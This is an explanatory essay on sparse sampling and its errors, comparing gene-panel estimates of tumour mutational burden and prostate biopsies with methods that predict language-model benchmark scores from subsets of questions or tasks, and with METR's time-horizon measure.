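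Calibration adjusts for such differences between panels. In the Friends project, a laboratory calibrates its panel in three steps, which it can carry out with software described in NCI's *tmbLab vignettes*, from the US National Cancer Institute:

1. Collect a set of tumours with both a panel reading and an exome value. The laboratory can simulate the panel readings from public exome data.
2. Fit a line that predicts the panel reading from the exome value, giving less weight to tumours whose readings scatter more.
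3. Use the line in reverse. For a new panel reading, find the exome value that would be expected to produce it, along with the range of exome values that could plausibly have done so.

In two examples from Precision Oncology News, a panel reading of 10.2 became 9.9 after calibration, with a range of 5.9 to 16.5, and a reading of 15 became 13, with a range of about 7 to 20. Both ranges include the cut-off of 10. Calibration can correct a panel that reads too high or too low on average, but it can't supply the mutations that fall outside the panel.

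The combined results show the same limit. Calibration brought the laboratories' readings closer to the exome value for 26 of 29 tumours, but *TMB consortium develops a TMB calibration tool*, a summary from the European Society for Medical Oncology, reports that calibration less often reduced a single laboratory's error across all its samples.

Differences of a few mutations between panels matter more at burdens near 10 than at 30 or 40, because the cut-off is 10. The differences are smaller there in absolute terms, so two of the project's investigators thought that doctors might rarely face a dilemma over this. How often they matter depends on how many patients have tumours close to the cut-off. In simulations by Budczies and colleagues, the three largest panels misclassified 5% to 6% of tumours across all cancers, but 10% to 12% of lung adenocarcinomas and 17% to 19% of squamous lung cancers,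 where burdens near the cut-off are more common. The same panels had correlations of 0.99 with the exome, partly because a few tumours have thousands of mutations.

The error rate also depends on the cut-off. *Impact of panel design and cut-off on tumour mutational burden assessment* simulated seven panels on 2,841 samples from cancers that had spread. As the researchers raised the cut-off, misclassification fell from as much as 30% to under 1%, presumably because few tumours have burdens close to a very high cut-off. The lower error rate does not justify choosing a high cut-off, which would deny the drug to patients who might benefit from it.

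Vega and colleagues concluded that a panel should cover more than 0.667 megabases to classify tumours adequately at the cut-offs in use. This minimum is low, because in a tumour with a burden of 10 mutations per megabase, a panel of that size would find fewer than seven mutations on average, and the estimated burden would have a standard deviation of 3.9 per megabase.

Budczies and colleagues propose adding a middle category for tumours that the panel can't classify reliably, wide enough that fewer than 5% of tumours are high on the panel but low on the exome, or the reverse. Stenzinger and colleagues tried three categories on their 20 tumours, with boundaries at 100 and 300 exome mutations. Agreement was 76.7%, hardly better than with two categories, but nearly all the errors were off by only one category. Only 1.5% of results were high instead of low or the reverse, and all of these came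 from the one tumour with badly degraded DNA. With three categories, a hospital could sequence the exome only for patients in the middle one.

### PROMIS and the search for prostate cancer

A doctor who suspects prostate cancer can take a biopsy, using a hollow needle to remove thin cores of tissue. In a standard biopsy, the doctor guides the needle with an ultrasound probe in the rectum and takes 10 to 12 cores from set areas of the gland. PROMIS, a British trial, measured how much cancer this method misses.

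El-Shater Bosaily, Parker and colleagues (2015) describe the design in *PROMIS*. They planned to include up to 714 men who had never had a biopsy. Each man first had a detailed MRI scan. He then had a template biopsy, which takes cores every 5 mm throughout the gland, followed by a standard biopsy under the same general anaesthetic. *What Type of Prostate Cancer Is Systematically Overlooked by Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance* notes that the clinicians who carried out and reported each test did not know the results of the others. The template biopsy served as the reference for both the scan and the standard biopsy.

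A later review, *MRI and Targeted Biopsy Essential Tools for an Accurate Diagnosis*, reports that PROMIS enrolled 740 men and compared 576, but its account of the results is muddled. It describes PROMIS as a randomised trial and attributes the main accuracy figures to a different trial, PRECISION, which gave 500 men either an MRI scan or a standard biopsy. Those figures almost certainly come from PROMIS, because measuring how much cancer a biopsy misses requires a more thorough biopsy of the same men.

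On that reading, the standard biopsy had a sensitivity of 48% for clinically significant cancer, the kind likely to need treatment, and MRI had a sensitivity of 93%. Of the men with a negative standard biopsy, 74% had no such cancer, compared with 89% of those with a negative MRI. The review does not give specificities, but if about 40% of the men had significant cancer, as its other numbers suggest, these figures imply approximate specificities of more than 93% for the standard biopsy and 33% to 44% for MRI.

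Out of 1,000 such men, 400 would have significant cancer. The standard biopsy would miss 208 of them, with few false alarms. MRI would miss only 28, but would raise suspicion in roughly 340 to 400 of the 600 men without significant cancer.

In PRECISION, doctors found cancer in 38% of the men assigned to MRI, who had a biopsy only if the scan looked suspicious, and in 26% of those assigned to a standard biopsy. This shows that starting with MRI finds more cancer, but not how much cancer both approaches miss.

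### Why a dozen cores miss a tumour

Imagine looking at the prostate along the direction of the needles, so that it appears as a flat shape of 1,200 square millimetres. Twelve evenly spaced needles would be 10 mm apart, and it would take 48 to put them 5 mm apart. If each needle passes through the whole gland, the chance of hitting a round tumour depends on its width:

| Width of tumour | 12 needles, 10 mm apart | 48 needles, 5 mm apart |
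|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 20% | 79% |
| 8 mm | 50% | 100% |
| 10 mm | 79% | 100% |

A standard biopsy is likely to do worse than this example. The needle enters through the wall of the rectum and takes a short core, so it reaches the back of the gland much more easily than the front. *Defining the level of evidence for technology adoption* describes the procedure as prone to systematic sampling errors. Taking extra cores from the usual areas won't help find a tumour in an area that the needle never reaches.

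Even when a needle hits a large tumour, it can clip only the edge and make the tumour look small. The man can then fall short of a definition of significant cancer, in the same way that a half-mouth examination misses cases of gum disease. *False Positive Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging Phenotypes in the Biopsy-naïve Prostate*, which studied 235 of the PROMIS men, records both how aggressive the cancer looked under the microscope and the longest stretch of cancer in any core.

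### Estimating a density or finding a lesion

A gene panel covers about 3% of the exome but can estimate mutational burden reasonably well when the burden is far from the cut-off. Mutations are spread over thousands of genes, so one stretch of DNA can largely substitute for another. If the panel omits a gene with three mutations, it will probably include other mutated genes that compensate. In the prostate, by contrast, healthy tissue at the back does not show whether there is a tumour at the front.

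Suppose cancer fills 5% of a man's prostate, and a doctor takes 12 tiny samples at random points. On average, 5% of the samples will contain cancer, matching the true proportion. But there is a 54% chance that none of them will, in which case the biopsy will miss the cancer. Averaging the results from 1,000 such men would give a good estimate of how much cancerous tissue they have in total, but it wouldn't help the men whose cancer was missed.

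The best sample placement also depends on whether the goal is to estimate a density or to search for a tumour. For a density, a random draw guarantees an unbiased estimate, and the exact positions matter little. In a search, random placement puts some needles close together and leaves gaps elsewhere. In the example above, 48 randomly placed needles would miss an 8 mm tumour about 13% of the time, while 48 on a regular grid would always hit it.

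Doctors can search more efficiently still by using MRI to choose where to aim a few needles. MRI covers the whole gland, but doctors often can't tell cancer from harmless changes on the scan, so they still need the cores. The share of those cores that contain cancer would greatly overstate how much cancer there is in the gland. Gene panels have a similar problem, because their designers chose the genes to find mutations, and laboratories now also use the panels to estimate the density of mutations.

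### When the reference is wrong

The template biopsy, the reference in PROMIS, can itself miss tumours. In the example with needles 5 mm apart, it would miss about a fifth of tumours 5 mm wide. If the standard biopsy hit one of these, the trial would count it as a false alarm, although the cancer was real. This couldn't happen in the gum studies, because every site in the short examination was also in the full one. Both biopsies will also have missed some cancers, which the sensitivity of 48% doesn't count.

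The order of the procedures may also have lowered the measured sensitivity. The men had the standard biopsy straight after the template biopsy, whose dozens of needle punctures could have caused swelling or bleeding. If this made the gland harder to sample, a standard biopsy done on its own would be somewhat more sensitive than 48%.

Researchers could avoid this problem by simulating smaller biopsies from the template cores, as with the gum records. *The concordance between the volume hotspot and the grade hotspot* reports that the pilot phase kept every core separate and recorded its position, so the simulation would be possible with those data. The full trial put several cores from the same zone into one pot, so their individual positions were lost.

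An exome measurement can also be wrong. *Influence of low tumor content on tumor mutational burden estimation* points out that the number of mutations a test detects depends partly on how much of the sample is tumour. If a sample contains a lot of healthy tissue, the burden can look too low even when the laboratory sequences every gene.

Errors in the reference can make the sparse test look worse than it is. Suppose the panel and the exome each put 90% of tumours on the correct side of the cut-off, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 82% of tumours, so a researcher who treats the exome as correct will put the panel's error rate at 18% when it is actually 10%. If both tests use the same poor sample, they may instead make the same mistakes, and the panel will look better than it is.

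The result also depends on which part of the tumour is sampled. Budczies and colleagues compared different regions of 100 lung tumours. Even with whole-exome sequencing, 11% of the tumours were above the cut-off of 199 mutations in one region and below it in another. With simulated panels, the figure was between 15% and 24%. Sequencing every gene in a sample from one region is still a sparse measurement of the tumour.

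Doctors ultimately want to know whether the drug will work. Budczies and colleagues also looked at 36 lung cancer patients who had received checkpoint inhibitors, and used the same cut-off to separate responders from patients whose disease got worse. The whole exome misclassified 6 of the 36, each of the three largest panels misclassified 7, and the two small panels misclassified 12 and 13. With so few patients, the difference of one between the exome and the large panels could easily be due to chance.

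## Tests on new and different models

Language models change more from year to year than the patients whose gums or tumours doctors examine, so a benchmark subset built on last year's models may be used to measure one that is much stronger or works differently. Tests that split the models at random can't show how accurate a subset is in that situation, so several newer studies deliberately chose target models that differ from those used to build the subset.

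### From weak models to strong ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Eighteen of these test language models, and the other is ImageNet, a set of 50,000 photographs for image recognition. They had complete records for 83 models on the six benchmarks taken from HELM Lite and for at least 84 models on each of the others. Each method estimated a target model's score on the full benchmark using that model's answers to 50 questions.

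They split the models in two ways and ran 100 trials of each. In the first split, a random three quarters of the models were source models and the rest were targets. In the second, the weakest half were source models and the strongest 30% were targets, which is closer to the situation of a developer whose new model is better than its predecessors.

The methods included Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks and several that nobody had yet applied to this problem. The simplest of the new ones draws 50 questions at random and fits a regression to the source models, which predicts a model's full score from its 50 answers. Another is the difference estimator. The table gives the average estimation gaps, in percentage points:

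| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Difference estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks, blended estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor Points, fitted lines | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
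| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |

With similar models, the regression reduced the average gap from 4.8 points to 2.9. Simply averaging scores on randomly chosen questions would take well over 100 questions to do as well. Searching through 10,000 random sets for the best one lowered the gap only to 2.7, so most of the gain came from learning how the answers relate to the full score, and very little from choosing the questions.

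With stronger models, the same regression was off by 13.6 points, about three times as much as the random mean. The difference estimator was the only one of the 11 methods that still beat the random mean on average, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. Its advantage was small, since the mean of about 65 randomly chosen questions would have been as accurate.

The methods that still worked fairly well mostly average the target model's own answers, while the ones that failed convert those answers into a score using relationships fitted to weaker models.

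### Why the regression fails

A simplified regression, with a single slope instead of 50 weights, shows how the error arises. Suppose the source models' full scores average 40%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and a model's score on the 50 questions typically differs from its full score by 7 points. A model from this group that scores 50% on the 50 questions probably scored a little high by chance. The best slope is 8²/(8² + 7²) = 0.57, so the model's estimated full score is 40 + 0.57 × 10 = 45.7%.

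If a new model scores 70% on both the full test and the 50 questions, the formula estimates its full score as 40 + 0.57 × 30 = 57%, which is 13 points too low. The slope is right for a group of models that average 40%, where a result of 70% on the 50 questions would be mostly luck, but the new model's result was not luck because it matches its full score.

In this example, 200 questions would reduce the error to about 5 points, because luck matters less in a longer test. In the real tests the error fell only from 13.6 points to 11.1, so there must be another cause, probably the questions that few or none of the source models could answer. If every source model gets a question wrong, it can't help tell them apart, and the regression gives it a weight of zero. Suppose this applies to 10 of the 50 questions and the new model answers 8 of them correctly. Those answers add 16 points to a plain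 average but nothing to the regression's estimate.

The difference estimator avoids both problems because it relies on the target model's own answers and uses the source models only to adjust for an easy or hard draw. If they are a poor guide to the new model, the adjustment does little good, but it doesn't pull the estimate towards their scores. (Zhang and colleagues fit the predictions to the same 50 answers, without cross-fitting, so they claim only that the estimate converges on the true score as the sample grows.)

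The adjustment reduces error more when the predicted and actual answers are more strongly correlated. When the sample is a small part of the benchmark, a correlation of 0.7 reduces the typical error by up to 29%, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by up to 13%. Zhang and colleagues observed average reductions of 30% with similar models and 13% with stronger ones. With 200 questions, the reductions fell to 12% and 2%, partly because 200 questions make up a large share of the smaller benchmarks.

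They also tested directly whether errors were larger for target models less similar to the source models. They measured similarity as the agreement between two models beyond what chance would produce. For example, two models that each get 80% of questions right would match on 68% by chance, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they actually match on 84%, their similarity is (84 − 68)/(100 − 68) = 0.5. Each target model's similarity is its average similarity to all the source models.

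Even in the random split, almost every method except the random mean tended to make larger errors on less similar targets. For the regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. The pattern is consistent but not necessarily strong, since a correlation of −0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in errors. The difference estimator showed the same tendency. On ImageNet, it was more accurate on average with 50 photographs than a random mean with 100, but less accurate for the least similar models.

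### New model families and stronger models

A new model can differ from earlier ones because a different company built it or because it is more capable. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) tested these differences separately and found that only greater capability made performance estimates much less accurate.

They chose questions one at a time with a method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance. A question is relevant if the source models' results on it are a good guide to their full scores, and redundant if those results largely repeat the results on questions already in the set. The method starts with the most relevant question, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy. They then predicted the full score from the answers, using a form of regression in which two correct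 answers together can count for more or less than the sum of their separate contributions.

This table compares their method with a random mean and the difference estimator on benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. There were 30 source models, and each target model answered 10% of the questions. Errors are averages in percentage points, and tau is Kendall's tau.

| Target models | Error, chosen questions | Error, random mean | Error, difference estimator | Tau, chosen questions | Tau, random mean |
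|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the source models | 1.54 | 2.80 | 2.38 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| From a family with no source models | 1.50 | 2.68 | 2.46 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Top 30%, sources from the bottom 70% | 7.58 | 3.15 | 2.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Top 30%, sources from the bottom 50% | 10.54 | 3.12 | 2.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

For the second row, Bowyer and colleagues held out a whole model family, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, in each trial. The chosen questions gave almost the same error as before, and the rankings were only slightly worse. Models from different companies often get the same questions wrong, so other families could substitute for the missing one.

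The last two rows repeat the weak-to-strong test. A reader could object that the original version left out the models between the weakest half and the strongest 30%, which a real developer would have results for. Including them in the pool of source models reduced the error from 10.5 points to 7.6, which is still more than twice the error of a random mean.

The rankings were also less accurate. A tau of 0.84 means that about 92% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0.51 about 76%. The method favours questions of medium difficulty, which separate the source models well. Bowyer and colleagues warn that much stronger models may get all of these questions right, in which case the answers can't show which model is best. A random set also includes questions that are hard for the stronger models.

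These results are not fully independent of the earlier ones, because Bowyer and colleagues used leaderboard records that Zhang's group had processed. The new results show that the failure also affects a newer and better method, but not that it would be equally severe on other benchmarks.

Bowyer and colleagues defend their method for the more common case in which the target models fall within the range of the source models. A developer may want to test dozens of versions of a mid-sized model during training, or try different prompts and settings on a finished one. Many existing models are weaker than these, and many are stronger. The method reduced the average error by almost half compared with a random mean. For the main tests, the team chose source models from across the full range of scores, and anyone using the method should do the same. With very few source models, tinyBenchmarks' broader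 selection gave smaller errors.

A subset chosen under one scoring rule can also work less well under another. On four coding benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues chose questions using success on a single attempt, then used them to predict success within up to 64 attempts. If a model solves a problem half the time on one attempt, and its attempts are independent, it will solve it at least once in four attempts 94% of the time. Questions of medium difficulty therefore become easy, and the broader sets from Anchor Points transferred better to the new rule.

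### Agent tasks of medium difficulty

An agent's results depend on both its model and its scaffold, the software that controls its tools, memory and retries. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* tested whether small sets of tasks still work when the scaffold changes, using eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

The study proposes running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents have passed. In item response theory, the information a result gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of passing the task. This product is 0.25 at a 50% pass rate, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and about 0.05 at 5%. This rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. Across six benchmarks with cost data, it would save about $447 per agent at median prices.

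The study tested the rule by choosing tasks without using results from the agents it would rank. One test left out all the agents that used a particular scaffold, and another used only agents submitted before the one being tested. In the first test, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was between 0.90 and 0.98 on the six benchmarks that allowed it.

Predicted scores were less reliable than predicted rankings. The study measures the accuracy of the scores with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² fell from 0.90 when single agents were left out to 0.65 when whole scaffolds were left out, while the rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, R² was negative with a scaffold left out, although the rank correlation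 was above 0.90.

Suppose three agents score 40, 50 and 60 on the medium tasks, and older results suggest that an agent's full score is 25 plus half its score on those tasks. Their predicted full scores are 45, 50 and 55. But all three use a new scaffold that can open very large files, which lets them solve some tasks that no earlier agent could solve. This adds 10 points to each full score, so the true scores are 55, 60 and 65. The predictions rank the agents correctly, but each is 10 points too low. R² is 1 − 300/50 = −5, because the squared errors add up to 300, while the squared differences between the true scores and their average add up to only 50.

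The ranking stays the same because the change affected all three agents equally. But the medium tasks can put agents on different scaffolds in the wrong order. For example, an agent on the old scaffold might score 60 on the medium tasks and have a full score of 55, while one on the new scaffold scores 50 on the medium tasks and has a full score of 60. A leaderboard that mixes scaffolds could contain many such pairs. The best evidence that this is often not a serious problem comes from Terminal-Bench, which had 101 agents on 23 scaffolds. The rule's rank correlation there was at least 0.975 in every test. The other seven benchmarks had only two scaffolds each.

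Scaffolds also do not explain all of the low R² values. The lowest average, 0.54, came from a random split that used 80% of the agents to predict the other 20%. Seven of the benchmarks had 13 to 38 agents each, so 20% is only about three to eight agents. If those few agents have similar scores, even small prediction errors produce a low R².

### Were the random tasks really worse?

The study calls random sampling unusable in practice because the quality of the ranking depends too much on the draw. It compared the medium tasks with 100 random sets of the same size in each test. These are the rank correlations, averaged over the tests:

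| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Medium tasks | Random tasks, average | Standard deviation between draws | Worst random result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.003 | 0.962 |
| GAIA | 77 | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.015 | 0.872 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 20 | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.026 | 0.695 |
| USACO | 81 | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.033 | 0.700 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 27 | 0.944 | 0.860 | 0.038 | 0.708 |
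| CoreBench Hard | 14 | 0.901 | 0.780 | 0.050 | 0.588 |
| Online Mind2Web | 86 | 0.921 | 0.808 | 0.062 | 0.543 |

On the first four benchmarks, the medium tasks were at most one standard deviation better than the average random set, and on Terminal-Bench they were no better. They were clearly better on the last three. The criticism is therefore fair for some benchmarks, but the worst random results exaggerate it, because each is the lowest of several hundred, while the medium tasks gave only one result per test.

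An evaluator draws a random set only once, so a bad draw is still a risk. But choosing medium tasks requires complete results from earlier agents, and an evaluator who has those results can use them to reject unbalanced random draws, as BestRand does. A random set also gives an unbiased estimate of the full score and a margin of error, which the medium tasks do not. The study advises against reporting raw scores on the medium tasks.

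All the correlations are also higher than they would be with a separate set of tasks. The 39 tasks from Terminal-Bench make up 44% of the full benchmark, so they would correlate with the full score even if they were unrelated to the other 50 tasks.

Much of the rule's success comes from excluding the hardest tasks. Choosing the easiest tasks worked nearly as well. Choosing the hardest was much worse than choosing at random, because nearly all the agents failed those tasks. But as agents improve, some of the excluded tasks will become the ones that distinguish the best agents. Bowyer and colleagues' method of choosing questions of medium difficulty failed in this way when all the target models were stronger. The agent study's targets varied in strength, and its Terminal-Bench data cover only three and a half months.

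*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* accepts this limit and recommends running the full benchmark after a large jump in capability and occasionally at other times. It also recommends choosing new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75, which seems low for benchmarks where the correlation normally exceeds 0.9. The rule also needs full results from at least five to ten agents to start with, and it doesn't suit every benchmark. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four of its 65 tasks in the required range.

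### Predicting one benchmark from others

A developer can also treat each benchmark as a single site, run a few, and predict the scores on the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) built a tool for this, BenchPress, in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected published scores from developers' announcements, technical reports and leaderboards, then kept the models and benchmarks with enough results. The final table has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but only 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%) contain a score.

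They found that two underlying factors account for most of the differences between models. The first is general capability. The second separates coding and long-document work from competition mathematics and web research. It may also partly separate older benchmarks from newer ones, since the mathematics contests date from 2026 and several of the coding tests are much older.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores and predicted them with different numbers of factors, two factors gave the smallest errors. Two factors also explained more than 90% of the variation in every block of the table with no gaps, but this is weaker evidence. One block contained only six models, which can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so the two largest factors would explain at least 40% of the variation even in random numbers.

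BenchPress fills the empty cells by matrix completion, which estimates the missing entries of a table from the patterns in the known ones:

1. Convert each percentage s to log(s/(100 − s)), as Anchor Points does with probabilities.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that the models with a score on it have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Calculate each model's average standing on the benchmarks for which it has a score.
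4. Assign two numbers to every model and two to every benchmark, one for each factor. For any model and benchmark, multiply the two first numbers together, multiply the two second numbers together, and add the results. This sum is a correction to the model's average standing.
5. Find the numbers by alternating. Begin with random values, hold the benchmarks' numbers fixed, and find the model numbers that best reproduce the known scores. Then hold the models' numbers fixed and improve the benchmarks' numbers, and repeat. A penalty on large numbers reduces the risk of fitting noise.
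6. For each empty cell, add the model's average standing to the correction, then reverse steps 2 and 1 to get a percentage.

Suppose a model is 0.8 standard deviations above average on the benchmarks it has taken, and its two numbers are 0.5 and −1.0. A benchmark it hasn't taken has the numbers 0.4 and 0.3. The correction is 0.5 × 0.4 − 1.0 × 0.3 = −0.1, so the model should be 0.7 standard deviations above average on that benchmark. If the converted scores there have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, the prediction is 0.9, which converts back to a score of 71%.

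Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. They then searched for the five benchmarks that best predicted the other published scores. The best set was GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set of five had a median error of 4.55. They chose and tested both sets on the same table of scores, so these two errors are probably close to a best case.

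In a harder test, they predicted the scores of 27 newer models, using only models released earlier and five known scores for each new one. The median error was 4.83 points, barely worse than for older models. This test differs in two important ways from the one in which regression failed on stronger models. Luck affects a score on a whole benchmark much less than it affects answers to 50 questions, so there is less reason to pull a high score towards the average. The predictions also used every model in the table released before the new one, not just the weakest half.

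The median error also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. Half the predictions are off by more than 4.83 points, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos use the median partly because a few errors are very large. BenchPress attaches a 90% prediction interval to each estimate, which is more useful than the median for a single decision. With an error of about 5 points, the predictions can help a developer decide which benchmarks are worth running, but they aren't accurate enough to choose between two leading models 3 points apart.

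*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) combines this task with prediction from a few questions. Its method uses stored answers from earlier models, even if those models answered different questions. The paper includes a proof that this method needs no more new answers than methods restricted to questions the models have in common.

### Gaps in the published scores

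The standard guarantees for matrix completion assume that every cell has the same chance of being known. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that BenchPress's table violates this assumption, because popular models have scores on popular benchmarks and newer models often have scores on different benchmarks from older ones.

One likely problem is that developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs 40 benchmarks and publishes only the 20 that make its model look best. The model is 1 standard deviation above average on those and 0.4 above on the others. A predictor that uses the published scores will estimate that the model is about 1 standard deviation above average on all 40. If a standard deviation is 12 points, the predictions for the unpublished benchmarks will be about 7 points too high.

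Hiding known scores would not reveal this error. If a researcher hides 10 of the 20 published scores and predicts them from the other 10, the predictions will look accurate, because the model is about 1 standard deviation above average on all 20. The reported errors of 4 to 5 points come from tests of this kind, so they measure accuracy on scores that someone chose to publish. Higher scores may be more likely to be published, which would make the selection correlation in Meng's identity positive.

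Missing scores can also hide differences in strength between models. BenchPress compares a model with the others tested on the same benchmark, so if only the strongest models have scores on a difficult new benchmark, a very good model may look average on it. The factors can correct for this only if enough models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks to connect the two groups.

Running a random sample of the missing combinations would show how large these errors are. The comparison would need care, because published scores are inconsistent. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, repeated runs with the same prompts can differ by 1 to 3 points, and a change in the testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points. Developers' own figures may also be optimistic. It is unclear how common those figures are, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos write in one place that about half of the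 scores come from outside the model's developer and in another that about four in five come from the developer.

For these reasons, Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress predicts the score that the public record would suggest, which may differ from the result of a new, controlled test. Their main results apply only to the scores available in May 2026, although they report that the method still works on an August update and on two independent collections.

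They also caution that a benchmark may still be worth running even when other scores predict its average. Running it can show which questions a model fails, whether the model may have seen the test material in training, and how it handles new kinds of data. Suppose BenchPress predicts that a model will score 70% on a new coding test, but the model would really score 50%. A developer who accepted the prediction without running the test wouldn't know there was a 20-point difference to investigate.

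## Audits of what evaluation suites contain

Even a complete benchmark is usually a purposive sample of a larger body of work. An auditor can study the gap between its full score and performance in real use by comparing the benchmark's contents with an outside description of the work, such as a government list of occupations.

An audit can show that a benchmark has no test items for some kind of work, or far more than that work's share, but not how wrong the score is. In Meng's identity, the error depends on the correlation between selection and performance, and an audit measures only selection. Suppose a benchmark closely matches 60% of a firm's work and contains nothing like the other 40%. If a model scores 80% on the benchmark and does equally well on the untested work, it would succeed at 80% of all the firm's work. That figure would be 48% if it failed at all the untested work and 88%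 if it succeeded at all of it. Narrowing this range requires results from the untested work.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely quoted measure of progress called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

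1. Assemble a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Pay skilled professionals to attempt them, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where no reliable times exist, use an estimate.
2. Run the AI agent on every task six times.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
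4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same form as the one in item response theory, with length in place of difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and b describes how quickly the chance of success falls each time the length doubles. With a horizon of two hours and b = 0.6, the agent has a 65% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 35% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it has an 80% chance of success, is 24 minutes.

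When METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent has an even chance on each two-hour task, and repeated runs add little information. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, running each task six times instead of once lowers the standard error of its success rate by about 15%, while using six times as many tasks would lower it by 59%.

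### Too few long tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the others. Five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which credits a report in The Decoder.

When a model solves most of the tasks in the suite, the 50% point falls where the suite has the fewest tasks, so the fit has to extrapolate from shorter ones. For example, if a model solves 92% of one-hour tasks and 77% of four-hour tasks, the curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 16 hours. If it solved 82% of the four-hour tasks, the crossing would be at about 39 hours, and at 72% it would be just under 10. With 50 four-hour tasks, the standard error of the four-hour success rate would be about 6 points, so chance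 alone could produce either result.

Enough long tasks would settle the question, but five are too few. A model with a 50% chance of solving each one will solve either at most one or at least four of them 38% of the time.

METR's published intervals show the same problem. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Metavert gives a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Adding long tasks helps. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

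METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", and since May 2026 METR's results page has carried the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The analysis also affects estimates more near the top of the range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

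METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the suite's task families, tasks and runs. This treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool, which they are not. The enlarged suite raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That change is within the earlier margin of error, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, a natural result of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". It adds that the update showed the importance of defining the distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

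The time a task takes humans is also an uneven scale of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time based on models whose horizons were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range may not apply to later models.

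### Tasks that a computer can mark

METR designed its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that software can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such scoring biases benchmarks towards clearly defined tasks and away from messy real-world work.

The bias probably makes the models look more capable than they are. Developers have made large gains in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. Being automatically checkable therefore both gets a task into the suite and makes similar tasks easier to train on, which would make the selection correlation positive. METR's findings also suggest an upward bias. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their measured performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead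 of using automatic tests. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

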